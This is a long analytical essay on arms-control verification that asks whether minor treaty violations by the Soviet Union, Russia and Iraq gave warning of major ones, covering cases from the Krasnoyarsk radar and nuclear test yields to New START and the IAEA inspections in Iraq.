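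The Soviet Union stopped work at Krasnoyarsk in October 1987. At the Moscow summit of May 1988, Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev offered to remove the radar's equipment if both countries promised not to withdraw from the ABM Treaty, and in September he proposed turning the site into an international centre for the peaceful use of space. The United States rejected both offers. It wanted the two main buildings demolished and their foundations blown up.

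### The argument in the White House

On 6 July 1988 Reagan's advisers met to decide whether to call the radar a material breach. They all accepted that it was a serious violation, but the State Department's *Minutes of a National Security Planning Group Meeting* show that they disagreed about the law, tactics and, less openly, how dangerous the radar was.

Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci wanted the declaration. He argued that the radar was part of a recurring pattern of construction, and that if Reagan would not act on so clear a case, no later president would act on a less clear one. Attorney General Edwin Meese thought the halt in construction changed nothing, and compared it to a burglar climbing back out of a window after he has already committed a crime by climbing in. Supporters also had the legal argument that, whatever the Soviets intended, the half-built radar had already used up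 some of the warning time on which the treaty relied.

Max Kampelman, a State Department negotiator, answered that "material breach" were "magic words" that would signal an intention to withdraw from the treaty. The United States could already respond in any way the treaty allowed. Declaring a material breach would add only the right to suspend or end the treaty, which no agency was proposing to do. Nitze expected the Soviet Union to use legal procedures to delay any American response for years. Deputy Secretary of State John Whitehead thought a declaration made little sense when the Soviet Union had just stopped building the radar.

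The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's senior military officers, also opposed the declaration. Speaking for them, General Robert Herres said that the radar could not be a material breach until it was operating, and that one radar did not add much to the danger of a breakout. "They can break out without this radar," he told the meeting. If he was right, the radar was a poor sign of a coming breakout, because a government that could break out without it had little reason to violate the treaty so visibly to get it. William Webster, the CIA director, personally considered the radar a material breach, but said it was probably meant to fill the early-warning gap. He said Soviet planners could not put a station on the edge of the country because "it's all wasteland up there".

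Reagan chose to warn the Soviet Union without yet declaring a material breach. At the treaty's five-year review in Geneva that August, American delegates said they might have to declare one if the radar stayed. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says* reported that the Soviet delegation still refused to dismantle it without concessions and that the meeting ended without agreement. The United States never declared a material breach, and two days before leaving office in January 1989, Reagan noted in his diary that there was no time left to change the finding.

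Gorbachev gave way eight months later. In a letter to the new president, George H. W. Bush, in September 1989, he promised to take the radar down without conditions. Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze told Secretary of State James Baker that it was an early-warning radar and that Moscow had chosen the site for convenience and to save money. In October, Shevardnadze told the Soviet parliament that the station was "an open violation". According to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*, he also said that the leadership had needed four years to "sort out matters". By February 1993, demolition had reduced the taller building from 19 storeys to five.

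### What the Soviet papers add

Soviet documents contradict Shevardnadze's account of four years of confusion. On 24 December 1986 Vitaly Katayev, an adviser to the Communist Party secretary in charge of the defence industry, wrote an internal note on the American charge. The National Security Archive, a research group in Washington, has published part of it. Katayev wrote that the radar "indeed contradicts the Article 6B of the ABM Treaty", because its antenna faced inland to detect any missiles coming from the northeast. He added that Soviet officials had repeatedly told the Americans that the radar was for space purposes, and that the Americans disputed this.

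Eleven months later Shevardnadze himself signed a memorandum on how to bargain over the radar, together with the defence minister, the head of the KGB and three other senior officials. It appears in the National Security Archive's *Considerations On issues relating to "violations" of the ABM Treaty*. The six men did not repeat the claim about space tracking, but they rejected the charge that the Soviet Union was laying the foundation for a nationwide missile defence. A denial in a confidential paper is stronger evidence than one made to a foreign government, especially when the defence minister has signed it. It is not conclusive, because the memorandum was also meant to prepare the line that Soviet negotiators would take.

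The fullest account of the original decision comes from Aleksandr Savel'yev and Nikolay Detinov, two former Soviet arms control experts, whose book Michael Krepon discusses in Arms Control Wonk's *Krasnoyarsk* (2019). The planners first considered a lawful site at Norilsk, in the far north, but they would have had to build on permafrost in harsh weather, without the necessary roads or railways. After much internal debate, support from Defence Minister Dmitri Ustinov and the General Staff decided the choice in favour of Krasnoyarsk. Savel'yev and Detinov call the economic rationale "the determining factor". The Politburo, the party's highest body, reportedly approved the plan in 1979. Former officials say that the government knew the site was illegal and expected the Americans to find it, but thought they would treat it as a technical violation.

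Savel'yev and Detinov had worked for the Soviet government, so they may have had a reason to say it chose the site to save money rather than as part of a plan to overturn the nuclear balance. US Defense Department officials dismissed the explanation about cost. *Puzzle at Krasnoyarsk*, a 1987 Los Angeles Times editorial, pointed out that two smaller stations elsewhere could have done the same work legally. That shows the Soviet government had a legal alternative, but not that the alternative was cheap. The two men's account is more credible because American intelligence officials had reached much the same explanation by 1985, from photographs and geography, when the Soviet government was still insisting that the radar was for space tracking.

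Podvig's *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?* uses Katayev's archive to reconstruct Soviet work on missile defence. The archive gives some support to the view that the radar was a step towards a wider defence. In 1978, a year before the reported decision on the radar, the government approved development of a system to protect "main administrative centers and military objects", which sounds like more than the single site the treaty allowed. In July 1985 it approved a much larger research programme on ground-based and space-based defences. It did not commit to deploying any of them, and the stated aim was to have the technology ready by 1995 in case a defence became necessary. American officials were therefore right that Moscow wanted to be able to build a wider defence one day, but they had much less reason to think it was preparing to deploy one in the 1980s.

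### Did something prevent a breakout?

Perhaps the warning was accurate and the radar was the first piece of a nationwide defence. In that case, the Soviet Union never built the rest because the United States pushed back or because Gorbachev changed Soviet policy.

American pressure helps explain why the radar came down. The United States insisted for six years that it be demolished, and in 1988 said it would sign no treaty on strategic weapons while the radar stood. Gorbachev wanted such a treaty. The National Institute for Public Policy gives most of the credit to American firmness and the rest to Gorbachev's arrival. But the pressure was milder than American statements suggested. Reagan declared in March 1987 that compliance was an essential prerequisite for new agreements, then signed the INF Treaty that December with the radar still standing. The United States also took no military measure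 aimed specifically at Krasnoyarsk.

It is much harder to show that pressure stopped a nationwide defence, because there is little sign that the Soviet Union was building one. The three leaders before Gorbachev gave low priority to good relations with Washington, and they had time to start on the other parts between the decision on the radar in 1979 and Gorbachev's arrival in March 1985. Yet the Soviet Union kept to its permitted 100 launchers around Moscow. It could conceivably have had a secret stockpile of interceptors, but the 1985 research plan makes this less likely, because it treated the technology for a wider defence as still to be developed.

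Gorbachev's government approved that research programme four months after he took office, so at first he oversaw more work on missile defence. This also counts against the idea that he cancelled an existing plan.

Moscow also had reasons to want the treaty to last. Soviet leaders had accepted it in 1972 partly because their defensive technology was inadequate and a race in defences would have taken resources from their offensive missiles. SDI then raised the prospect of such a race against a richer opponent. In the memorandum of November 1987, the six officials suggested as a last resort that the Soviet Union strip the radar of its equipment if both countries agreed not to withdraw from the treaty for ten years. A government planning to cheat might well want its rival bound in this way, but it would be less likely to give up, in exchange, the part of a defence that takes longest to replace.

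Washington was still right to demand the radar's demolition, even though the prediction of a Soviet nationwide defence that often came with the demand was probably wrong. A finished station would have made it slightly quicker for a later Soviet leader to build such a defence, whatever Ustinov had intended, and tolerating it would have weakened the rule for both sides. It was the United States that eventually left the ABM Treaty, in 2002, in order to build missile defences.

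## Did minor violations give warning of Moscow's major ones?

The Krasnoyarsk radar was one of seven subjects in the first American report on Soviet compliance, which President Reagan sent to Congress in January 1984. Later administrations kept publishing such reports, so we can compare the small violations Washington recorded with the large ones that came to light. The large ones include the Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme and Russia's deployment of a cruise missile that, according to the United States, the INF Treaty banned. Small breaches of the relevant treaty gave little useful warning of either.

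### What Washington alleged

The Reagan Library (1984) has published Reagan's message and a summary of the seven findings. The administration graded its confidence in them, from plain violations down to "likely" ones, and conceded that the evidence for three was ambiguous. Three of the seven findings concerned SALT II, a 1979 agreement on long-range missiles and bombers that the US Senate never ratified but both governments had said they would observe.

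| Subject | Finding in January 1984 | What happened later |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and toxin weapons | Violation | Russia acknowledged a Soviet biological programme; scientists disputed the charge about toxins |
| Late or incomplete notice of a 1981 military exercise | Violation of a political commitment | Moscow gave notice of later large exercises, with minimal detail |
| Krasnoyarsk radar | Almost certain violation | Moscow admitted it in 1989 |
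| Coding of signals from missile tests | Violation | Lapsed when Washington stopped observing SALT II in 1986 |
| SS-25, an alleged second new type of missile | Probable violation | Still on the American list of violations in 1993 |
| Deployment of the SS-16 missile | Probable violation | Lapsed with SALT II |
| Nuclear tests above 150 kilotons | Likely violation | Washington dropped the charge in 1990 |

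The General Advisory Committee on Arms Control and Disarmament, a panel of private citizens that advised the president, went much further. After a year studying Soviet behaviour since 1958, it gave Reagan its conclusions in December 1983. According to Time's *A report on arms infractions*, the committee found "material breaches" of half of the 26 agreements it examined. Time's *Questions About Soviet Cheating* put the total at 17 breaches and ten suspected ones. Most of the members were hawks who doubted the value of arms control, and the committee relied heavily on data from David Sullivan, a former CIA analyst whom the government's arms control agency had fired in 1981. The committee thought Moscow might be testing American resolve, or spreading confusion to hide something more serious.

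Reagan withheld the document for ten months, until conservative senators forced its release. In a covering letter (Reagan Library, 1984), he pointed out that no government agency had formally reviewed or approved the committee's methods or conclusions. "We couldn't embrace the thing even if we believed it," a White House official told Time, explaining that doing so would make it hard to justify negotiating with Moscow at all.

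Some of Reagan's supporters reached a still higher total, counting 32 alleged violations in the U.S. Senate's *Letter to the President from Senate on Soviet Arms Control Violations* (1985). Anyone who used these documents to calculate how often small violations led to large ones would get very different answers depending on the list they chose, even before checking whether the charges were true.

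Some officials tried to predict a major defection from small breaches. The U.S. State Department's *National Security Decision Directive 260*, from early 1987, covers the smaller activities that defence officials linked to the Krasnoyarsk radar, along with the use of air-defence radars during missile-defence tests. Reagan's officials called the evidence on several of these activities ambiguous or insufficient, but after each one they wrote that it and other activities suggested the Soviet Union "may be preparing an ABM defense of its national territory". No such defence followed. The activities together would have been good evidence of such a plan if each had been unlikely without one, but a country that was improving its air defences and its lawful missile defence around Moscow could have done most of these things anyway.

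The minor violations did lead the United States to abandon SALT II. When Reagan announced the decision in May 1986, he gave the pattern of Soviet non-compliance as his main reason. That November, the US Air Force deployed a bomber that put the country over the treaty's limit.

### A false alarm about nuclear tests

The charge about nuclear tests was wrong. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in July 1974, limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Both governments pledged to observe it from 1976, although the US Senate did not approve it until 1990. The two governments agreed that one or two slight, accidental breaches a year would not count as violations.

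American analysts estimated the size of Soviet tests from the seismic waves that reached stations outside the country. Van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification*, give the formula:

magnitude = A + B × log(yield) + site correction

The analysts took A and B from earlier explosions of known size, mostly in Nevada. The rock deep under Nevada is hot and absorbs much of the energy in seismic waves. The rock under the main Soviet test site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, is colder and transmits the waves well, so an explosion there looks bigger than an equal one in Nevada unless analysts correct for the difference. American scientists had known about the problem since the mid-1960s. In 1965 the United States set off an 80-kiloton explosion in Alaska, and the Nevada formula gave a yield of 300 kilotons.

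When the treaty took effect, US Air Force analysts reported Soviet tests well over the limit, and the Carter administration protested in private. In 1977 the Air Force's scientific reviewers agreed unanimously that the estimates needed a site correction. But they recommended only about half the correction the data suggested, to be fairly sure of not underestimating Soviet tests.

Because the scale is logarithmic, making half the correction reduces the error only to its square root. If the Soviet site had behaved exactly like the Alaskan one, a 3.75-fold overestimate would have shrunk to about 1.9-fold, and an 80-kiloton test would still have looked like 155 kilotons. Such a cautious figure is useful to military planners, who need to know the worst an opponent may have done, but it is a bad basis for an accusation because it makes lawful tests look illegal.

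The treaty called for the two sides to exchange the yields of some past tests, which would have shown how large the site correction should be. But the exchange depended on ratification, and the United States did not receive the data until June 1988.

The estimates also had random error. American officials described them as accurate to within a factor of two, meaning that 95% of measurements of a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. Defense Department witnesses therefore told Congress that a Soviet test measured at 150 kilotons might have been 300. Van der Vink and Paine answer that a 300-kiloton test had less than one chance in 40 of measuring 150 or below. If the errors were independent, the chance of two such tests both measuring that low was less than one in 1,600, so a government could not have relied on random error to hide a series of illegal tests.

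An honest government that tests right at the limit will also appear to exceed it about half the time. Around ten of more than 200 Soviet tests had best estimates above 150 kilotons, but the same methods put roughly as many American tests above that limit. Seismologists who used surface waves found that the seven largest Soviet tests between 1976 and 1982 were nearly identical in size and close to 150 kilotons, as one would expect from engineers working up to a limit. The seismologist Lynn Sykes argued in *The Yields of Soviet Strategic Weapons* (January 1987) that American estimates were generally too high and that the treaty had held back Soviet warhead development.

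In 1987 the State Department, the Energy Department and the CIA did not think a violation was probable, but the arms control agency, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the Defense Secretary's office did. Reagan broke the tie in favour of the accusation. Hafemeister believes politics influenced the decision, because the charge helped Washington resist Gorbachev's call for a complete ban on nuclear tests.

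In June 1988 William Burns, the director of the arms control agency, told Congress that the United States could not yet verify Soviet compliance beyond reasonable doubt, and gave this as the reason for thinking a violation likely. But measurements would be just as poor if a country were complying, so their poor quality is not evidence of cheating.

That August and September, scientists from each country measured an explosion at the other's test site. The Americans preferred to lower a cable into a hole beside the bomb and calculate the yield from how fast the blast crushed the cable. After the Soviet test, the White House said the experiments had proved that this method worked (Reagan Library, 1988). The same method had put the American explosion in Nevada at 155 to 163 kilotons, according to press reports that van der Vink and Paine cite. The State Department insisted that the Nevada test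 was within the limit, and Soviet seismologists agreed, putting it at 140 kilotons.

In February 1990 the Bush administration stopped calling the Soviet violations "likely", though it still wrote that "past evidence suggested" some tests had been too large. Ford (2020), a much harder critic of Moscow, reviewed the American reports in *Russian Arms Control Compliance* while serving as an assistant secretary of state in the Trump administration. He concluded that the joint experiments showed the Soviet Union had not cheated.

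Van der Vink and Paine blame officials who opposed further limits on testing and exaggerated the uncertainty to delay them. Both favoured a complete ban, so they were not neutral, but opponents of test limits certainly found the accusation useful. The Heritage Foundation made it part of its case against the treaty in *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* (1984). Because the accusation concerned several tests and appeared in report after report, there seemed to be a pattern of violations, but much of this apparent pattern came from one wrong number.

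### Small breaches of treaties that Moscow mostly kept

Charges under the INF Treaty were better founded, but the two sides settled most of the six that Washington listed in 1993 with simple corrections. Soviet officials corrected their data, changed how crews moved missiles, and agreed to give notice before moving training launchers. After crews parked SS-20 missiles just outside two sites for destroying them, the sites' boundaries were redrawn. American inspectors changed the X-ray procedures that the Soviet side had objected to.

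A more serious problem appeared in early 1990, when East Germany announced that it was destroying its SS-23s, a type of missile the treaty banned. Washington had not known that East Germany had any. The Soviet Union had failed to declare 72 SS-23s in East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria. It said it had transferred them before the treaty came into force, and none of the three countries was a party to it. American officials concluded that Moscow had negotiated in bad faith and had probably broken the treaty's rules on destroying the missile sections that carry warheads. Hafemeister adds that American negotiators had never asked about such arrangements, partly because they did not want to discuss the Pershing missiles that West Germany owned and controlled jointly with the United States.

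The 72 undeclared SS-23s were a much better reason for suspicion than a parked launcher, since Moscow had kept quiet about them. They equalled about 30% of the 239 SS-23s it declared and destroyed, but less than 4% of the 1,846 missiles of all types it destroyed under the treaty. Those 1,846 missiles could have carried 3,154 warheads, while the United States gave up 856. An analyst who took the 72 missiles as a sign of a larger hidden force would have been wrong. In *Letter to Congressional Leaders Transmitting the Report on Soviet Noncompliance*, Bush (1991) sent Congress a special report on the SS-23s but also said that the demand for strict compliance was producing results.

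Another small violation went on for decades. The 1963 treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere also prohibits underground tests that spread radioactive material beyond the testing country's borders. Soviet underground tests repeatedly spread such material abroad, and in 1991 the United States declared that Moscow's test programme had breached the treaty ever since it came into force. Yet the Soviet Union never resumed testing in the atmosphere, which the treaty was mainly meant to prevent. The leaks reflected poor containment and some indifference to the rule, but they were not evidence of whether Moscow wanted to resume atmospheric tests.

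### The secret biological programme

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans countries from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons. In spring 1979 an outbreak of anthrax killed more than 60 people in Sverdlovsk, a Soviet city in the Urals. Soviet officials blamed infected meat. American officials concluded that the anthrax had come from a military biological facility in the city, and in 1984 the US administration accused the Soviet Union of maintaining an offensive biological weapons programme.

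Later evidence supported both conclusions. Soviet scientists who moved to the West, beginning with Vladimir Pasechnik in 1989, described weapons work at supposedly civilian institutes. In 1992 Russian President Boris Yeltsin admitted that military work had caused the outbreak. In 1994 the American biologist Matthew Meselson and his colleagues showed that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the facility. Ford notes that Russia has also acknowledged inheriting offensive biological programmes from the Soviet Union.

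Moscow expanded its biological weapons programme in the early 1970s, around the time it signed the Biological Weapons Convention. The 1979 Sverdlovsk outbreak was therefore evidence of a major violation already under way, and even an analyst who fully understood it at the time would have been years too late to predict the decision to expand the programme.

Minor violations could hardly have given an earlier warning, because the convention had no inspectors and at first required no regular declarations, so a government had few minor duties to neglect while it broke the main one. The INF Treaty, by contrast, had so many rules about data, notices and inspections that even a largely compliant government broke several. The number of recorded minor violations therefore depends heavily on how many minor duties a treaty contains.

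The same 1984 finding included a much weaker charge, that Moscow had supplied toxins for attacks in Laos, Cambodia and Afghanistan. Biologists who examined samples of "yellow rain", the supposed toxin, found that many consisted largely of bee droppings. The administration had stated this charge as firmly as the one about the weapons programme, and more firmly than the one about Krasnoyarsk, which Moscow later admitted. The administration's confidence grades were therefore only a rough guide to which charges were true, though the mistaken accusation about nuclear tests had one of the weakest grades.

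### A banned missile behind a clean record

After the early problems with the INF Treaty, American officials recorded no new ones for many years. In the reports for 2010 through 2013, they wrote that no issues had been "raised in the intervening period". By then Russia had been testing a banned ground-launched cruise missile, the 9M729 (which the United States also calls the SSC-8), since 2008. American officials later dated the start of its secret development to about the mid-2000s.

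Podvig and Woolf explain how the tests could escape notice. The treaty allowed a country to test a cruise missile meant for ships or aircraft at any range from a fixed launcher on land, but not to put the same missile on a mobile launcher afterwards. According to the United States, Russia first tested the 9M729 from a fixed launcher to a range over 500 kilometres, and then from a mobile launcher to a shorter range. Each test could look lawful by itself, so the violation became clear only if analysts could show that both launchers had fired the same missile.

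Violations had also become harder to detect. The treaty's inspections ended in May 2001, after which each side relied on satellites and other intelligence. American agencies may have known more than they published, since their reports leave out secret matters. In 2013, an outsider using the published INF record to forecast Russian behaviour would have seen no violation, major or minor.

The United States raised the missile with Russia in May 2013 and accused it publicly in 2014. Russia denied the charge and asked for evidence. It also complained about American drones, target missiles used in American missile-defence tests, and land-based launchers that might be able to fire cruise missiles. The treaty's commission did not hold a formal meeting on the dispute until late 2016, and Washington did not publicly name the missile until late 2017. American officials shared their evidence with some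 NATO allies, but gave neither Russia nor the public the part meant to show that the two missiles were identical.

Podvig and Woolf think this secrecy made the dispute harder to settle than the one over Krasnoyarsk, where both sides at least agreed on what had been built. The Obama administration also wanted Russia to begin by admitting a violation, even an accidental one. Meanwhile, Russia moved from tests to full production and deployed several battalions. Washington declared a material breach in December 2018. It gave six months' notice of withdrawal on 2 February 2019, and the treaty ended on 2 August.

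By 2004, according to Ford, Russia was openly seeking to end or change the INF Treaty. This was not a violation, but it was the one useful warning, because a government that argues in public against a treaty's central rule has a visible motive for breaking it. Russia's open opposition fits what followed much better than the misplaced launchers of 1988 do.

Russia's conduct under other treaties also gave some warning. In 2003 and 2005 American officials found its declarations under the Chemical Weapons Convention incomplete. From 2004 to 2008 it restricted observation flights that the Open Skies Treaty allowed, and in 2007 it suspended its participation in a treaty limiting conventional forces in Europe. An analyst who considered all these treaties would have had more reason to worry in 2008 than one who read only the INF reports. But that analyst would probably also have expected Russia to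 violate limits on long-range nuclear weapons, and the United States found it in compliance with those for the next decade.

### The red box and the end of New START

Moscow's record on long-range weapons was good partly because of which issues Washington chose to pursue. START, the 1991 treaty that cut these weapons, barred both sides from adding warheads to an existing type of missile, or from calling a slightly altered missile a new type to avoid that rule. By the mid-2000s Russia was retiring its old multiple-warhead missiles and producing only the single-warhead Topol-M. In 2007 it tested a Topol-M with several warheads and declared it a new type, the RS-24.

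Podvig and Woolf write that this would normally have been a violation, and arguably a militarily significant one, since it let Russia deploy hundreds of warheads it could not otherwise have fielded. The United States did not complain. New types were supposed to have functional differences that inspectors could see, and the RS-24 had none, so officials from the two countries agreed that Russia would mark the missile's launcher with paint or something similar and attach a red-painted box to the missile's container.

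In the 1980s Washington had reacted very differently to a similar problem with the Topol-M's predecessor, the SS-25. Moscow claimed that this new missile was only a version of an old one, and Washington called it a probable violation. In 2007 Moscow claimed that the RS-24, a version of an old missile, was new, and Washington helped it find a way to comply. The rules differed in detail, but a count of official accusations would include the SS-25 but not the RS-24.

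Under New START, which replaced START and came into force in 2011, the United States and Russia could each deploy up to 1,550 long-range nuclear warheads. American officials consistently found Russia in compliance up to 2020, though they had some questions about how it carried out the treaty. The two governments extended it for five years in 2021. Inspections had stopped during the Covid-19 pandemic, and in August 2022, six months after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia refused to resume them.

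In early 2023 the State Department called this a violation and said it could no longer certify that Russia was complying. President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation that February, though his government said it would keep to the weapons limits. The United States responded by withholding data and revoking the visas of Russian inspectors.

In January 2025 the State Department reported that Russia might have exceeded the warhead limit "by a small number" during parts of 2024. Dodge (2025), a strong critic of the treaty, asks in *Next Steps in Arms Control?* how anyone could know the number was small when inspectors had not visited for years. The objection is fair, although satellites can still count missiles and submarines, if not the warheads each one carries. The possible excess came after Russia had openly stopped cooperating, so it was not an early warning of the suspension.

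Moscow refused inspections about six months before the suspension. Both acts followed from the war and Moscow hid neither, which weakens the case for counting the refusal as a small breach that foretold a larger one. The suspension was also not clearly a major defection, since the treaty's central promise was to limit weapons and nobody has shown that Russia broke that limit by a wide margin.

In September 2025, Putin offered to observe New START's limits for another year after it expired if the United States did the same. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, and no treaty has since limited either country's long-range nuclear weapons. A Russian build-up of any size would therefore not break New START, so a record of violations could not reveal it.

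### Did compliance follow relations with Washington?

Ford finds that, across the whole record, Moscow cheated more when it saw the United States as an adversary and less when relations were good. Much of the history fits this explanation. American officials listed nine cases of Soviet violation in 1985, when relations were bad. As relations improved, the Soviet Union corrected problems under the INF Treaty, admitted the Krasnoyarsk violation, and agreed to share data on chemical weapons. After relations soured again in the 2000s, Russia developed the 9M729 missile and broke several other commitments.

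The biological programme fits much less well. Moscow expanded it in the early 1970s, when the superpowers were signing treaties and relations were improving. In 2005, after years of much better relations, American officials still believed that Russia had an offensive programme. In 2020 they could not conclude that Russia had destroyed what it inherited or turned it to peaceful use. The undeclared SS-23s also fit poorly, since Moscow kept them secret while it was improving relations and destroying other missiles.

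Relations with Washington became very bad after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, but for years afterwards Russia complied with New START while violating the INF Treaty. If hostility alone determined compliance, it should have broken both.

Ford's evidence also comes from American accusations, which can change with US-Soviet relations even when Soviet behaviour does not. Washington charged Moscow with illegal nuclear tests during a hostile period and dropped the charge about the same tests after relations improved. It accepted the RS-24 when it wanted to avoid a dispute. Ford was defending an administration that had just left the INF Treaty and was leaving Open Skies, so he had reason to emphasise Russian violations. This does not make the violations he lists false, but it weakens the claim that Russian conduct changed as sharply as the reports suggest.

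Moscow's incentives explain some of the cases that the state of its relations with Washington does not. When New START took effect, Russia was already below its limits on deployed warheads and launchers, and the treaty restrained a richer rival, so Russia gave up little by complying, even in years when relations were bad. The INF Treaty, however, barred Russia from a class of missile that some of its neighbours were free to build, and Russian officials complained about this. Russia therefore had a reason to cheat before relations reached their worst.

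## Why was Iraq misjudged in both 1990 and 2003?

Iraq had a clean safeguards record while it secretly worked on nuclear weapons, just as Russia later had a clean INF record while it developed its banned cruise missile. In November 1990 IAEA inspectors found all of Iraq's declared nuclear material in place, but Iraqi scientists were working towards a bomb in buildings the inspectors had never entered. Twelve years later American and British officials made the opposite mistake, reading Iraq's obstruction and incomplete declarations as signs of hidden weapons. Their governments invaded in March 2003, and searchers found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons and no active nuclear programme.

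### A clean inspection in November 1990

Iraq joined the NPT in 1969, and IAEA inspectors visited its nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, twice a year. According to Thorne (1992), in *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq*, they saw two research reactors, a small laboratory for making fuel, and a store, which together took up not much more than a quarter of the site. Iraq had raised earth banks 30 to 40 metres high around Tuwaitha to protect it from air attack. In an account from PNNL, an American government laboratory, someone who helped prepare the later inspections recalls that escorts took the earlier inspectors to only two or three facilities, and that the inspectors did not know what was happening behind the banks.

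IAEA inspectors measured the material Iraq had declared and compared it with Iraq's accounts. A match meant that none of the declared material had been removed. The comparison could not detect uranium that Iraq had mined or imported without telling the IAEA, because that uranium never entered the accounts.

According to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1995), a study for the US Congress, the IAEA's member states had given it neither the political support nor the money to look for secret plants. The agency could ask for a special inspection of an undeclared site, but it needed a reason to suspect the site and the state's permission to enter. Newspapers had speculated for years about secret work in Iraq, but Thorne writes that the agency had no hard information and that national governments held what little other information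 existed.

On 27 November 1990, nearly four months after Iraq invaded Kuwait, the IAEA announced that its inspectors could account for all the safeguarded material in Iraq. The British minister Douglas Hogg repeated this to Parliament (Hansard, 1990). A week later another member asked whether the government would look into how reliable the inspection had been. Hogg declined, saying the government had confidence in the IAEA's procedures (Hansard, 1990).

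The announcement was correct but poor evidence about Iraq's intentions. Both a country with no weapons programme and one running its programme on undeclared uranium would have passed this inspection, so the result had a likelihood ratio close to 1.

Even the material Iraq had declared was less secure than it appeared. After invading Kuwait, Iraq started a crash programme to make a single bomb from the highly enriched reactor fuel that inspectors were counting. Outsiders learned of the programme only in 1995. The IAEA estimated that turning such fuel into bomb components would take one to three months, but routine inspections were about six months apart.

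### What inspectors found after the war

Iraq's defeat exposed it to much more intrusive inspection. UN Security Council Resolution 687, passed on 3 April 1991, required Iraq to declare all its work related to nuclear weapons. UNIDIR notes that the IAEA's new mandate went beyond Iraq's safeguards agreement. A new UN Special Commission, UNSCOM, had similar powers over chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. Iraq answered on 18 April that it had nothing to declare, but nine days later it listed some nuclear material and buildings.

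The first IAEA team arrived on 14 May. It soon located most of the safeguarded material, including highly enriched fuel that Iraqi staff had buried in farmland during the bombing. The inspectors learned less from the suspect buildings at Tuwaitha, because Iraqis had stripped out the equipment, wrecked some of the buildings further after the air raids and scattered debris to cover traces of earlier work. At Tarmiya, a site that Iraq said made transformers, the inspectors noticed far more electrical capacity than such a factory would need.

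Just after the team left, reconnaissance photographs showed Iraqis digging up large discs near Tuwaitha. Veterans of the American wartime bomb project studied the inspectors' pictures of Tarmiya, and the discs turned out to be magnets for calutrons, machines that enrich uranium by electromagnetic separation. The United States had abandoned this method decades earlier. A second team tracked the magnets to a military camp, but guards kept the inspectors out for three days and the equipment disappeared. At the next camp, two inspectors climbed a water tower and saw a convoy leaving by a rear exit. Their colleagues chased it and photographed nearly a hundred loaded vehicles. Iraqi personnel fired warning shots, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

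On 7 July Iraq admitted that it had a large enrichment programme. It also had nearly 400 tonnes of natural uranium that it had never reported. The IAEA's Board found Iraq in non-compliance on 18 July and reported it to the Security Council. In a Board debate that September, an Australian delegate called it the first such case in the history of the NPT, according to the IAEA's record.

The details of a much smaller breach came out only after the finding. Iraq's July declaration had mentioned laboratory work on plutonium. The IAEA's *Iraq's Non-Compliance with Its Safeguards Obligations* (1991) recounts that on 27 July, Iraqi officials confirmed that their scientists had secretly planned to make several kilograms of uranium fuel, irradiate it in a reactor that the IAEA inspected, and separate plutonium from it. The Board heard that they had produced three grams this way, but according to Thorne,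 inspectors removed six grams of clandestine plutonium in September.

Iraq called the three grams insignificant. The amount was less than a two-thousandth of a significant quantity, and a German delegate conceded that the IAEA might have exempted it if Iraq had reported it. The French delegate thought the amount did not matter, because other states needed to be able to trust Iraq's word. By then they had good reason to doubt it. In September inspectors had seized documents in Baghdad, including a progress report on the design of a nuclear weapon. When the inspectors refused to give the papers back, Iraqi guards held them in a car park for days.

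Iraq's plutonium work therefore gave no warning of its larger enrichment programme. Inspectors discovered the enrichment programme first, and the IAEA had not found Iraq in breach of its safeguards agreement before the war. The plutonium work could have been an early sign, since Iraq used a safeguarded reactor for it, but the inspectors missed it. Had they caught it in 1990, three grams of plutonium would have been about as consistent with an unreported experiment, like the ones South Korea later admitted, as with a bomb programme. The discovery might at least have justified a demand to see the rest of Tuwaitha, where the IAEA later acknowledged that Iraq had done secret work in undeclared buildings. Governments drew up the Additional Protocol partly to close this gap in access.

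A Canadian delegate warned the Board not to expect the same success elsewhere. The inspectors had such strong powers because Iraq had attacked a neighbour and lost the war that followed, and the next violator might not do either.

### How secret disarmament came to look like concealment

American intelligence officials were dismayed to learn how much they had underestimated Iraq's weapons programmes before the 1991 Gulf War. Jervis (2010), a political scientist who had studied the 2003 failure for the US government, argues in *Why Intelligence Fails* that they overcorrected, becoming unlikely to miss a real weapons programme but more likely to see one where none existed.

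In a 2006 review of their own mistakes, excerpted in Time (2012), CIA analysts concluded that Iraq's leaders had apparently panicked when the 1991 inspections proved more intrusive than they expected. The leaders secretly destroyed much of the material they had not declared, along with the evidence that it had existed. This broke Resolution 687, which required destruction under international supervision, and left Iraq unable to prove later that the weapons were gone.

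For years Iraqi officials admitted to past activities only when inspectors confronted them with direct evidence. They sometimes moved papers and equipment out of the back of a building as inspectors arrived at the front. According to a chronology from the Washington Institute, an American research group, Iraq admitted on 1 July 1995 that it had once had an offensive biological weapons programme, and on 17 August that it had produced the weapons.

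Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and a central figure in the weapons programmes, defected between those two admissions. The CIA's reviewers concluded that Iraq, fearing what he would reveal, then gave up widespread deception and began to cooperate more. But the new disclosures also showed how much Iraq had hidden, and American analysts took them as further proof of its skill at concealment. Officials became more suspicious about Iraq's current weapons as a result, even though the admissions concerned past ones.

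Kamel told interviewers that Iraq had destroyed its old chemical and biological stocks and that the programmes were moribund. But the public heard that he had said the programmes were continuing. Jervis could not establish who had spread this false account, or why American agencies paid so little attention to Kamel's real testimony.

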